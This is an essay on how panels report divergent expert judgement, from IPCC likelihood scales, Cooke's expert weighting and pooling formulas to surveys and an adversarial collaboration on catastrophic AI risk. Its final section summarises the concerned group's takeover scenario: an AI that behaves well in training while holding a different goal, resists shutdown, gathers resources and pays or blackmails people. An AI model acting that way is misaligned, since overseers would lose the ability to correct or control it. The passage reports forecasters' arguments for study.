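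Past assessments can provide a further test, as long as researchers choose the cases before learning how they turned out. A researcher could list every numerical projection in a set of old reports, including reports on medicine and economics, and count how many proved too mild. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least 20 out of 30 projections would be too mild by chance only about 5% of the time. The projections would have to be largely independent, because thirty forecasts from the same ice-sheet model would provide little more evidence than one.

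## Ways to report a spread of expert judgement

When the members of a panel privately give very different estimates, the panel has to decide what to publish. Suppose ten experts put the chance of some disaster this century at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The panel could pick a word that covers most of these answers. It could test the experts and give more weight to those who do well, or ask them all to reconsider. It could combine the ten numbers with a formula, or describe the disaster separately without giving a probability. Several of these choices would hide the 50% estimate from readers.

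### Calibrated language

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for describing uncertainty. Authors use one of them, the likelihood scale, when they can estimate a probability.

| Term | Probability | How many of the ten experts could accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 0 |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 0 |
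| Likely | 66–100% | 0 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 1 |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 9 |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 8 |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 5 |

Nine of the ten experts could sign a statement that the disaster is "unlikely", although their estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. Readers would learn roughly where most of the panel stands, but not which of those chances to prepare for, or that the tenth expert thinks the disaster is as likely as not. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution when authors have enough information to give one.

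The other scale expresses confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, which gives nine possible combinations. They then usually use the combination to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", with some freedom over which to pick.

The cell's ratings of evidence and agreement show whether scientists lack evidence or disagree about it, which the confidence level does not. "Robust evidence, low agreement" suggests that scientists have plenty of data but interpret it differently, while "limited evidence, high agreement" suggests that they share a view without much to base it on. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to print the cell when evidence is limited and agreement is low. They also warn that confidence is not a probability. "Low confidence" in a large rise in sea level means that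 scientists don't know much about it, but a reader could easily think the rise is improbable.

Panels can also win agreement by being vague. In 2010, after the mistake about Himalayan glaciers, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's report, *Climate change assessments*, criticised the 2007 volume on impacts for attaching high confidence to statements that nobody could refute. For example, the volume gave "very high confidence", then defined as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, to the statement that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. It did not specify which impacts, when, or how much warming would cause them. The 2010 guidance removed the numbers from the confidence scale, but *Confident, likely, or both*, a later study of three IPCC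 special reports, notes continuing criticism that the distinctions between the scales are unclear.

Readers often misunderstand the likelihood terms too. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and colleagues tested the terms on people in 24 countries for a study published in 2014. Participants read, for example, that heatwaves would "very likely" become more frequent. The IPCC meant a probability above 90%, but most participants took it to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University. People generally interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

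This error would make a "very unlikely" disaster sound more probable than the authors meant, which is the opposite of what critics of consensus fear. But the earlier experiment with science undergraduates suggested that readers could underestimate the chance of very damaging outcomes. A panel therefore can't assume it knows in which direction readers will err.

Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of people in Budescu's study who understood the most extreme terms correctly. Even then, only 40% of answers matched the IPCC's definitions, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that participants' own opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers. Budescu (2016) also proposed that the IPCC let authors print a narrower range than the standard one when the data justify it, such as "likely (65%–75%)". This would give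 readers more information, but the authors would first have to agree on the range.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

In an expert elicitation, each expert gives probabilities individually under a fixed procedure. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way of weighting experts by how well they estimate quantities whose true values the organisers already know or can look up. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe Cooke's method as the best known of its kind and "fairly demanding".

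Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice could raise the sea. The team held one two-day workshop in the United States and one in Britain in 2018, with 22 experts in total. The method has five steps:

1. **Ask test questions.** Each expert answered 16 questions about glaciology, giving a median, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile. An earlier ice-sheet elicitation had asked, for example, how much mass Iceland's ice caps gained or lost in 2009–10.
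2. **Score accuracy.** About 5% of the true values should fall below an expert's 5th percentiles, 45% between the 5th percentiles and the medians, 45% between the medians and the 95th percentiles, and 5% above those. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.
3. **Score informativeness.** Narrower ranges earn a higher score, so experts can't do well just by giving enormous ranges.
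4. **Multiply the scores.** An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.
5. **Combine the forecasts.** The organisers take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for the questions they actually care about.

To score accuracy, the organisers compare the observed share of true values in each of the four intervals, s, with the expected share, p:

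2n × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here n is the number of test questions. A standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into a probability. If an expert's 16 true values fall 1, 7, 7 and 1 into the four intervals, the score is about 0.99. If four fall into each interval, half of the values lie outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them, and the score is about 0.001.

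In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Bamber and colleagues report that the experts' scores ranged from 0.52 for the most accurate to about 0.00000001 for the least. They set the cut-off at 0.01, which left eight experts, two of whom had 58% of the weight between them. A cut-off chosen purely to maximise the combined score would have left only those two. The team preferred to keep more experts, which made the resulting ranges somewhat wider.

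For 5°C of warming, the experts' weighted judgements gave a median of 51 cm for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. Adding the other causes of sea-level rise brought the median to 111 cm and the 95th percentile to 238 cm. Bamber and colleagues emphasised that a rise of more than two metres was over twice the IPCC's upper value from 2013. That comparison is a little unfair, because the IPCC's value was the top of a "likely" range, which leaves up to a third of the probability outside. The top of the experts' own likely range was 174 cm, still much higher than the IPCC's 98 cm for a roughly similar amount of warming.

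The team also asked how likely extremes were to occur together, for example how likely surface melting in Greenland was to exceed an expert's 95th percentile if the flow of ice into the sea had done so. The probability would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but the same heat could drive both. Including these connections raised the estimates by roughly 15%. In *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) reanalysed the answers and again found that the connections made the upper tails fatter. A panel that assesses each danger in a separate chapter and treats them as independent can miss this effect.

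Weighting experts by performance can remove extreme estimates. Before the 2018 workshops, the organisers sent participants a worked example from a smaller elicitation, for 3°C of warming by 2100. With all nine experts weighted equally, there was a 5% chance that ice sheets would add more than 112 cm to sea level. Performance weighting left only two experts and lowered that threshold to 72 cm. The excluded experts had done worse on the test, so they may have been wrong, but they lost their influence without anyone having to answer their arguments about ice sheets.

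The best evidence for Cooke's method comes from tests in which researchers set the weights using some of the test questions and then checked them on the others. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) reports that in one such analysis of 62 elicitations, performance weights did better overall than equal weights. Cooke has an obvious interest in this result, though other researchers did the analysis. A bigger limitation is that all the questions had answers that someone could look up. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that it can be difficult to calibrate experts on phenomena nobody has observed. A glaciologist who is good at estimating last year's ice loss may have no special skill at predicting whether ice cliffs will collapse in 2090.

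The organisers also have to turn each expert's three percentiles into a full distribution, which they can do in several ways. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* tried three interpretations of one set of expert assessments and found that the projected contribution from Antarctica depended heavily on the choice, especially in the tails. So if an elicitation reports a 1% chance of some extreme, part of that figure may come from the analyst's interpretation.

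Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal constructed a "consensus distribution" from an earlier ice-sheet elicitation. In their commentary replying to that work, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke concluded that this amounted to averaging the experts' percentiles. For two bell curves, averaging percentiles gives the same result as averaging means and standard deviations, the compromise that gave the city with the sea wall odds of 1 in 11,000 instead of 1 in 42. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke tried averaging percentiles on the test questions from 33 elicitations. The result failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of them, and at the 0.1% level in nine. This is evidence from real experts that compromise can produce bad forecasts, although here analysts averaged the judgements afterwards, whereas a panel would negotiate them.

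### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without the influence of rank and personality. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the middle half of the answers, and asks people with unusual answers to explain them. The experts read the explanations and answer again. The coordinator repeats this until the answers stop changing much or a fixed number of rounds is complete.

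Anonymity lets a junior expert disagree with a famous one, and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The written reasons may persuade others that an outlier has noticed something important. But people can see where the middle of the group is, and moving towards it is easier than defending an unusual number.

Suppose the ten experts see that their median is 1.5%, and each moves halfway towards it. The median stays at 1.5%, so the result looks stable. The highest estimate falls from 50% to about 26%, and the average falls from 9.0% to 5.2%, although the experts have learned nothing about the disaster except what the others think. The estimates would also have converged if the expert at 50% had persuaded the others, so convergence alone doesn't show that a group's answer has improved.

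Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that every author write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts. The InterAcademy Council had already noted that informal procedures, "especially" those designed to reach consensus, produce different results from formal elicitation, and often put less weight in the tails. This supports Oppenheimer's argument that consensus plays down extremes. However, formal elicitation also asks people more carefully about very high and very low values, so the need for agreement may explain only part of the gap.

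Experts' answers don't always converge after they see each other's. At the 2018 ice-sheet workshops, the organisers presented preliminary results on the second day and invited the experts to discuss them and revise their answers, but few did. Unlike a typical Delphi coordinator, the organisers didn't need the answers to converge, because they planned to combine them by formula. A Delphi panel could make convergence easier to judge by publishing the first-round answers beside the final ones, with the reasons people gave for changing.

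### Three formulas for pooling

The simplest way to pool probabilities is to take their mean:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle estimate when the panel lists them in order, or halfway between the two middle ones if the number of experts is even. The third formula uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The panel multiplies all the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

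oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

This is the geometric mean of odds. For the ten experts, the mean is 9.0%, the median is 1.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.0%. The table shows how these figures change when a few of the answers change.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten as given | 9.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
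| The expert at 50% says 90% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Both experts at 0.1% say 0.001% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| The expert at 50% leaves the panel | 4.4% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The mean is high because it adds up percentage points, and the expert at 50% supplies 5 of the 9 points. The two experts at 0.1% could cut their estimates a hundredfold and the mean would hardly move. The geometric mean of odds works with ratios, so very low estimates count as much as high ones. On this scale, 0.1% is as far below 2% as 30% is above it. An expert who answered exactly zero would bring the pooled figure to zero whatever the other nine answered. The median depends only on the middle of the ranked answers, so it doesn't change with how extreme the highest and lowest are.

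The choice of formula may determine what a reader decides to do. With a warning threshold of 5%, of the three figures only the ten experts' mean would justify a warning.

The mean is the right choice if the experts rely on rival theories, one of which is correct, and the reader has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each has an even chance of being right, the probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%. The mean also suits calculations of expected loss, because the average of the losses that the ten experts would predict equals the loss predicted by their average probability. However, one careless or exaggerated answer can dominate the mean.

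The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all the experts have considered much the same evidence and differ because each has overestimated or underestimated its strength by some factor. It also gives the same answer whether the panel pools its estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose scientists make a discovery that is three times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, every expert's odds should triple, so their geometric mean triples too.

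The mean doesn't have this property if the experts' weights stay equal. Two experts at 1% and 50% have a mean of 25.5%, which the discovery should raise to 51%. But if each expert updates first, they move to about 3% and 75%, and their mean is only 39%. A defender of the mean can reply that the discovery is also evidence about whom to trust, because it was more likely on the pessimist's view than on the optimist's. Bayes' rule then raises the pessimist's weight from 50% to 66%, which brings the weighted mean back to 51%.

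In comparisons on settled forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds has tended to do better than the mean. These comparisons are a weaker guide for disasters that have never happened, since nobody can count how often such forecasts come true.

The median is a sensible choice if some members may have misunderstood the question or exaggerated to influence the result, since one such answer can hardly change it. It is also the figure that a majority rule would produce and, like that rule, it can fail to reflect the views of a large minority. Four of the ten experts could raise their estimates to 90% without changing the median.

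A panel should choose its formula before anyone sees the answers, or members will be tempted to pick the one that gives the number they like. It should also print the ten estimates, which would fit on one line of a summary.

### Storylines for extremes

Sometimes experts understand an extreme outcome so poorly that they don't want to give it a probability. The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science described several such outcomes as "low-likelihood, high-impact" storylines. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how a series of events could unfold. It starts with a condition, such as very high emissions, goes through the consequences one by one, and ends with an estimate of how bad the result would be.

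The sea-level storyline explains how seas could rise nearly 2 metres by 2100 if warming is strong, Antarctic ice shelves break up early, ice cliffs collapse and Greenland loses ice faster. The authors drew partly on Bamber and colleagues' elicitation, but they had low confidence in the numbers and kept them out of the main range.

The 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues advised authors to consider judging causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. For example, scientists may have no idea how likely an ice shelf is to collapse but be fairly sure that the glaciers behind it would speed up if it did. If they report only their low overall confidence, readers won't learn that they are fairly sure about the glaciers.

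A storyline therefore preserves the size of the danger and the way it could happen. It can also include warning signs, such as cracks in a particular ice shelf. Members who disagree about the probability can all sign it, because they only have to agree that the events are possible.

That last advantage is also the method's main weakness. A city official who reads that a rise of 2 metres "cannot be ruled out" doesn't know whether its chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, and these would justify very different sea walls. The label "low-likelihood" makes this worse because the IPCC uses it both for outcomes whose probability is low and for outcomes whose probability nobody knows well, so readers may feel reassured by an estimate that the authors never made.

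A detailed story can also seem more probable than it is. If a storyline has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only a 17% chance. But the same outcome might also come about in ways the storyline leaves out, which would make the outcome more likely than the storyline. An elicitation could complement the storyline by asking each expert how likely the outcome is by any route. Experts who can't give a single number could give a range, such as 0.1% to 10%, and explain why it is so wide.

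### Advice to the IPCC

None of these methods will help if the authors have already left out an opposing view. The InterAcademy Council's committee thought an assessment should consider all reasonable views but need not give them equal weight, or even describe them all fully. John Christy, who later wrote the Energy Department's climate report with four others, told the committee that lead authors did not always cite views they disagreed with. Some respondents to its questionnaire made the same complaint.

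The committee recommended that lead authors document that they had considered a range of scientific views, and that review editors check this. A chapter could, for example, cite every paper the team considered and explain how the authors reached their conclusions. The committee also found it unclear whose judgements the confidence and likelihood ratings in the 2007 report represented. It asked authors to provide a "traceable account" of how they arrived at each rating.

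This would help a patient reader reconstruct a dispute. But a list of papers doesn't show how many of the report's authors found them convincing, and an account deep in a chapter won't reach someone who reads only the summary. The advice would be more useful if authors also recorded the individual estimates that Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested they write down before discussion.

The IPCC quickly accepted some of the advice. The guidance it issued that November asks for traceable accounts in the chapters and encourages authors to provide information about the tails of distributions. It is weaker than the review on elicitation. The committee wanted authors to use formal procedures for key results "where practical", but the guidance only asks them to consider doing so when appropriate.

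The seventh assessment gives the IPCC a chance to revisit these choices. In a paper for governments, IPCC chair Jim Skea proposed workshops on methods of assessment, alongside others on "diverse knowledge systems" (IPCC, 2025). Participants would recommend ways to synthesise and represent knowledge before the authors first met. Governments were less ready to hold a separate expert meeting on high-impact events and tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly). The session that approved the outlines of the three volumes deferred a decision on it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*. Such a meeting would be a natural place to discuss whether the next set of storylines should come with probabilities.

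## What experts disagree about on catastrophic AI risk

Real estimates can differ as widely as those of the ten imaginary experts, which ran from 0.1% to 50%. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 well-informed people in spring 2023 how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Their first answers ranged from one in a billion to 65%.

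### Recent surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute has been surveying a panel of AI experts, known as LEAP, since mid-2025. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers the 277 experts who responded in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. The panel also includes "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions.

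In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panellists answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

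| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A median doesn't show how much the experts differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all subjects, about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The split was similar for the two camps in the sea-wall example, where a compromise forecast badly understated the chance of a flood because it left out the disagreement.

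Experts agree much more about smaller disasters. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gives 70%. So people who think extinction is very unlikely may still expect AI to do serious harm.

Surveys define "catastrophe" differently. In a Delphi study in late 2025, 272 AI experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nothing changed. A million deaths or a $100 billion loss was enough to count as catastrophic in that study, whereas the threshold in the LEAP question is more than 800 million deaths. The trade publication IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the Delphi experts spread their probabilities across middling and catastrophic harm, and interprets this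 as doubt about how bad the harm would be rather than whether it would happen.

Results also depend on who answers. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%. Most of them presumably work on the problem because they consider it serious, so they don't represent AI experts in general. The question also covered futures in which everyone survives but humans no longer control what happens.

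Even forecasting specialists can make mistakes with wording. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected that the institute had treated answers to one question as ordinary probabilities, when the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress. The institute revised its report in response.

### The 2023 survey and the 2022 tournament

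The frequently quoted 5% chance of extinction comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each was asked one of several versions of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, the median was 5% for every version except one, where it was 10%. Answers varied widely, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

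Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited answered the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a UCL survey with open-ended questions, in which only about 3% of researchers raised existential risk themselves. The site is anonymous, so this figure needs some caution, but it doesn't contradict the first survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction. Someone who gives that estimate might well mention misinformation first, since it is already happening.

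In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters joined the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks, which rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, including extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

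By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the AI benchmark results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%, according to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

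This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about how quickly AI will improve. It is a much weaker reason to accept their estimate of extinction risk, because someone can be right about test scores and wrong about what a capable system would do with its abilities.

### A tool or an agent

Field, a researcher on a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, asked experts about the beliefs behind their estimates. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly authors from a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded.

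Respondents' answers tended to form two clusters. Those who see AI as a controllable tool were more likely to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own (37% of all respondents agreed), that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35%), and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated (43%). Those who see advanced AI as an agent that may become uncontrollable tended to expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge spontaneously (51%).

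However, the clusters overlap. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said those risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person can think others exaggerate a danger and still want someone to work on it.

Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with this idea, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

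Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But scepticism could also be why people don't know it, since those who already worry about AI have more reason to read the research than those who find its premises implausible. The link is also fairly weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Respondents also read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their views barely changed.

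The sample limits what anyone can conclude. About one person in ten replied, perhaps those already interested in the subject. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the study. The concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so each side could say the other lacked relevant knowledge.

### Eight weeks of argument

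Rosenberg and colleagues ran their study partly to find out whether more reading and discussion would reduce the disagreement. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts in the field, from the 2022 tournament. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

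Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held moderated video calls with members of the other group. On the calls, they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
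| Median at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Much of the small convergence may therefore have come from the news rather than the debate. The mean of all 22 final answers is about 12%, far above any sceptic's answer.

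The definition of catastrophe explains some of the gap, because the sceptics thought mass death considerably more likely than extinction. Even so, the median sceptic put the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity at 1%, while the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their forecasts. The best one for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. For one typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

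| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers find the abilities, the gap widens to 30.3 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. If they don't, it narrows to 19.2. Pooling the pair's own forecasts gives a 22% chance that testers find them, so the expected gap is

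0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

Knowing the answer to the best question that anyone could find would therefore remove only about one point of the disagreement on average.

This is partly arithmetic, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Anyone with a very low estimate will expect most evidence to leave it low. The sceptics could still change their minds if something they thought improbable happened. For example, their median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the dangerous abilities.

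### The best case for each side

The sceptics argue that extinction by 2100 would require five things to happen. Developers would have to build a system far more capable than people. It would have to acquire goals that made killing everyone worthwhile, and its makers would have to miss this or fail to correct it. It would then need enough power over the physical world to kill everyone, and humanity would have to fail to stop it. If each step has a 25% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

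The sceptics add that killing everyone is extremely hard, because some people live in remote places and would survive most disasters. They also argue that deception and violence are risky for an AI, since they take effort and could lead to its detection. One concerned participant, Stella, thought the sceptics had a good argument about gradual progress. If AI improves smoothly, the most advanced system will face many others nearly as capable, which may have reasons to keep existing institutions running. The sceptics also distrust long arguments about unprecedented events, especially when these rely on vague terms such as "intelligence" and nobody has observed the crucial steps.

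The concerned participants think survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. Companies and countries have strong incentives to build systems more capable than people before their competitors do. Such a system could pursue almost any goal better if it had more resources and nobody could turn it off. Developers don't know how to give it exactly the goals they intend, and it may behave well in training because it has learned a goal that only happens to produce good behaviour there. It could kill people without hating them, either because it considered them a threat to its plans or by using up resources they need to live. It might not need robots if it could work through computers and through people it paid or blackmailed.

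On this view, people must make AI safe, detect failures, restrain competition, prevent misuse and keep control as systems improve. If each has a 95% chance of succeeding given that the ones before it succeed, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Neither calculation contains an extreme number, yet the results are close to the two groups' starting medians of 0.1% and 25%. The 25% and 95% figures are only illustrations, but they show that the groups need to settle whether a single failure is enough for catastrophe or people would usually have further chances to recover.

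Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the concerned and sceptical groups understood each other, because each could summarise the other's best arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary omitted the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics may have understood each danger separately without taking in the claim that connected them.

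### Where the forecasts diverge

The groups' median forecasts on narrower questions help to locate the dispute:

| Event | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Testers find AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
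| Most experts who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 | 5% | 5% |
| Government requires testing of AI models before release by 2030 | 10% | 80% |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century but disagreed about how soon it would transform the world. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development. The sceptics expected robotics and commercial adoption to lag behind, and thought some important tasks would need people for a long time.

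Evidence has since brought experts and superforecasters closer together on the pace of progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two sets of forecasts, made nine months apart, in which the same LEAP panellists rated AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do.

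Most of the dispute would probably remain even if experts agreed on how fast AI will progress. The median LEAP expert thinks rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely as slow progress does. In the 2023 debate, the concerned group's final median estimate of the risk was about 170 times the sceptics'. The studies asked about different catastrophes, so this comparison is rough.

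The disagreement over whether AI will seek power seems to matter more. The sceptics accepted that a system could have dangerous goals but saw no reason to think these much more likely than harmless ones. They wanted evidence of power-seeking in real systems. The concerned group thought dangerous behaviour would follow from most goals, so the absence of examples in early systems only mildly reassured them.

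Both the concerned forecasters and the sceptics gave a 5% chance of a theoretical solution by 2030 to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If one appeared, the median forecast of catastrophe would fall to 2% in the concerned group and stay at 0.1% among the sceptics. The sceptics expected ordinary testing, restrictions and corrections to keep AI safe enough without a theoretical breakthrough.

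The concerned group also expected governments to do something. They thought compulsory testing much more likely than the sceptics did, but neither group's median forecast would change if testing became compulsory. The two groups disagree about whether institutions will respond well enough and early enough. In the 2026 LEAP survey, both optimists and pessimists thought rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity.

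The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered that foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models be suspended. The order didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released. A sceptic of catastrophic risk could see it as a sign that governments will intervene, while a concerned reader could point out that this government acted only after release.

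### Disagreement about evidence

Philosophers call a disagreement deep when sharing evidence doesn't resolve it, because the parties differ on what the evidence shows or on what counts as evidence. The dispute over AI risk fits this description fairly well. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

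Participants disagreed about what some events would mean. Ten of the 22 thought that economic growth above 15% a year would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. In both groups, some took such growth as a sign that dangerous AI was near, and others as a sign that people could control powerful AI.

The concerned participants and the sceptics also trusted different people. Participants considered how their forecasts would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. The median concerned forecast would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. It is sensible to defer to people with good judgement, but two groups can keep disagreeing if each defers only to its own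 side.

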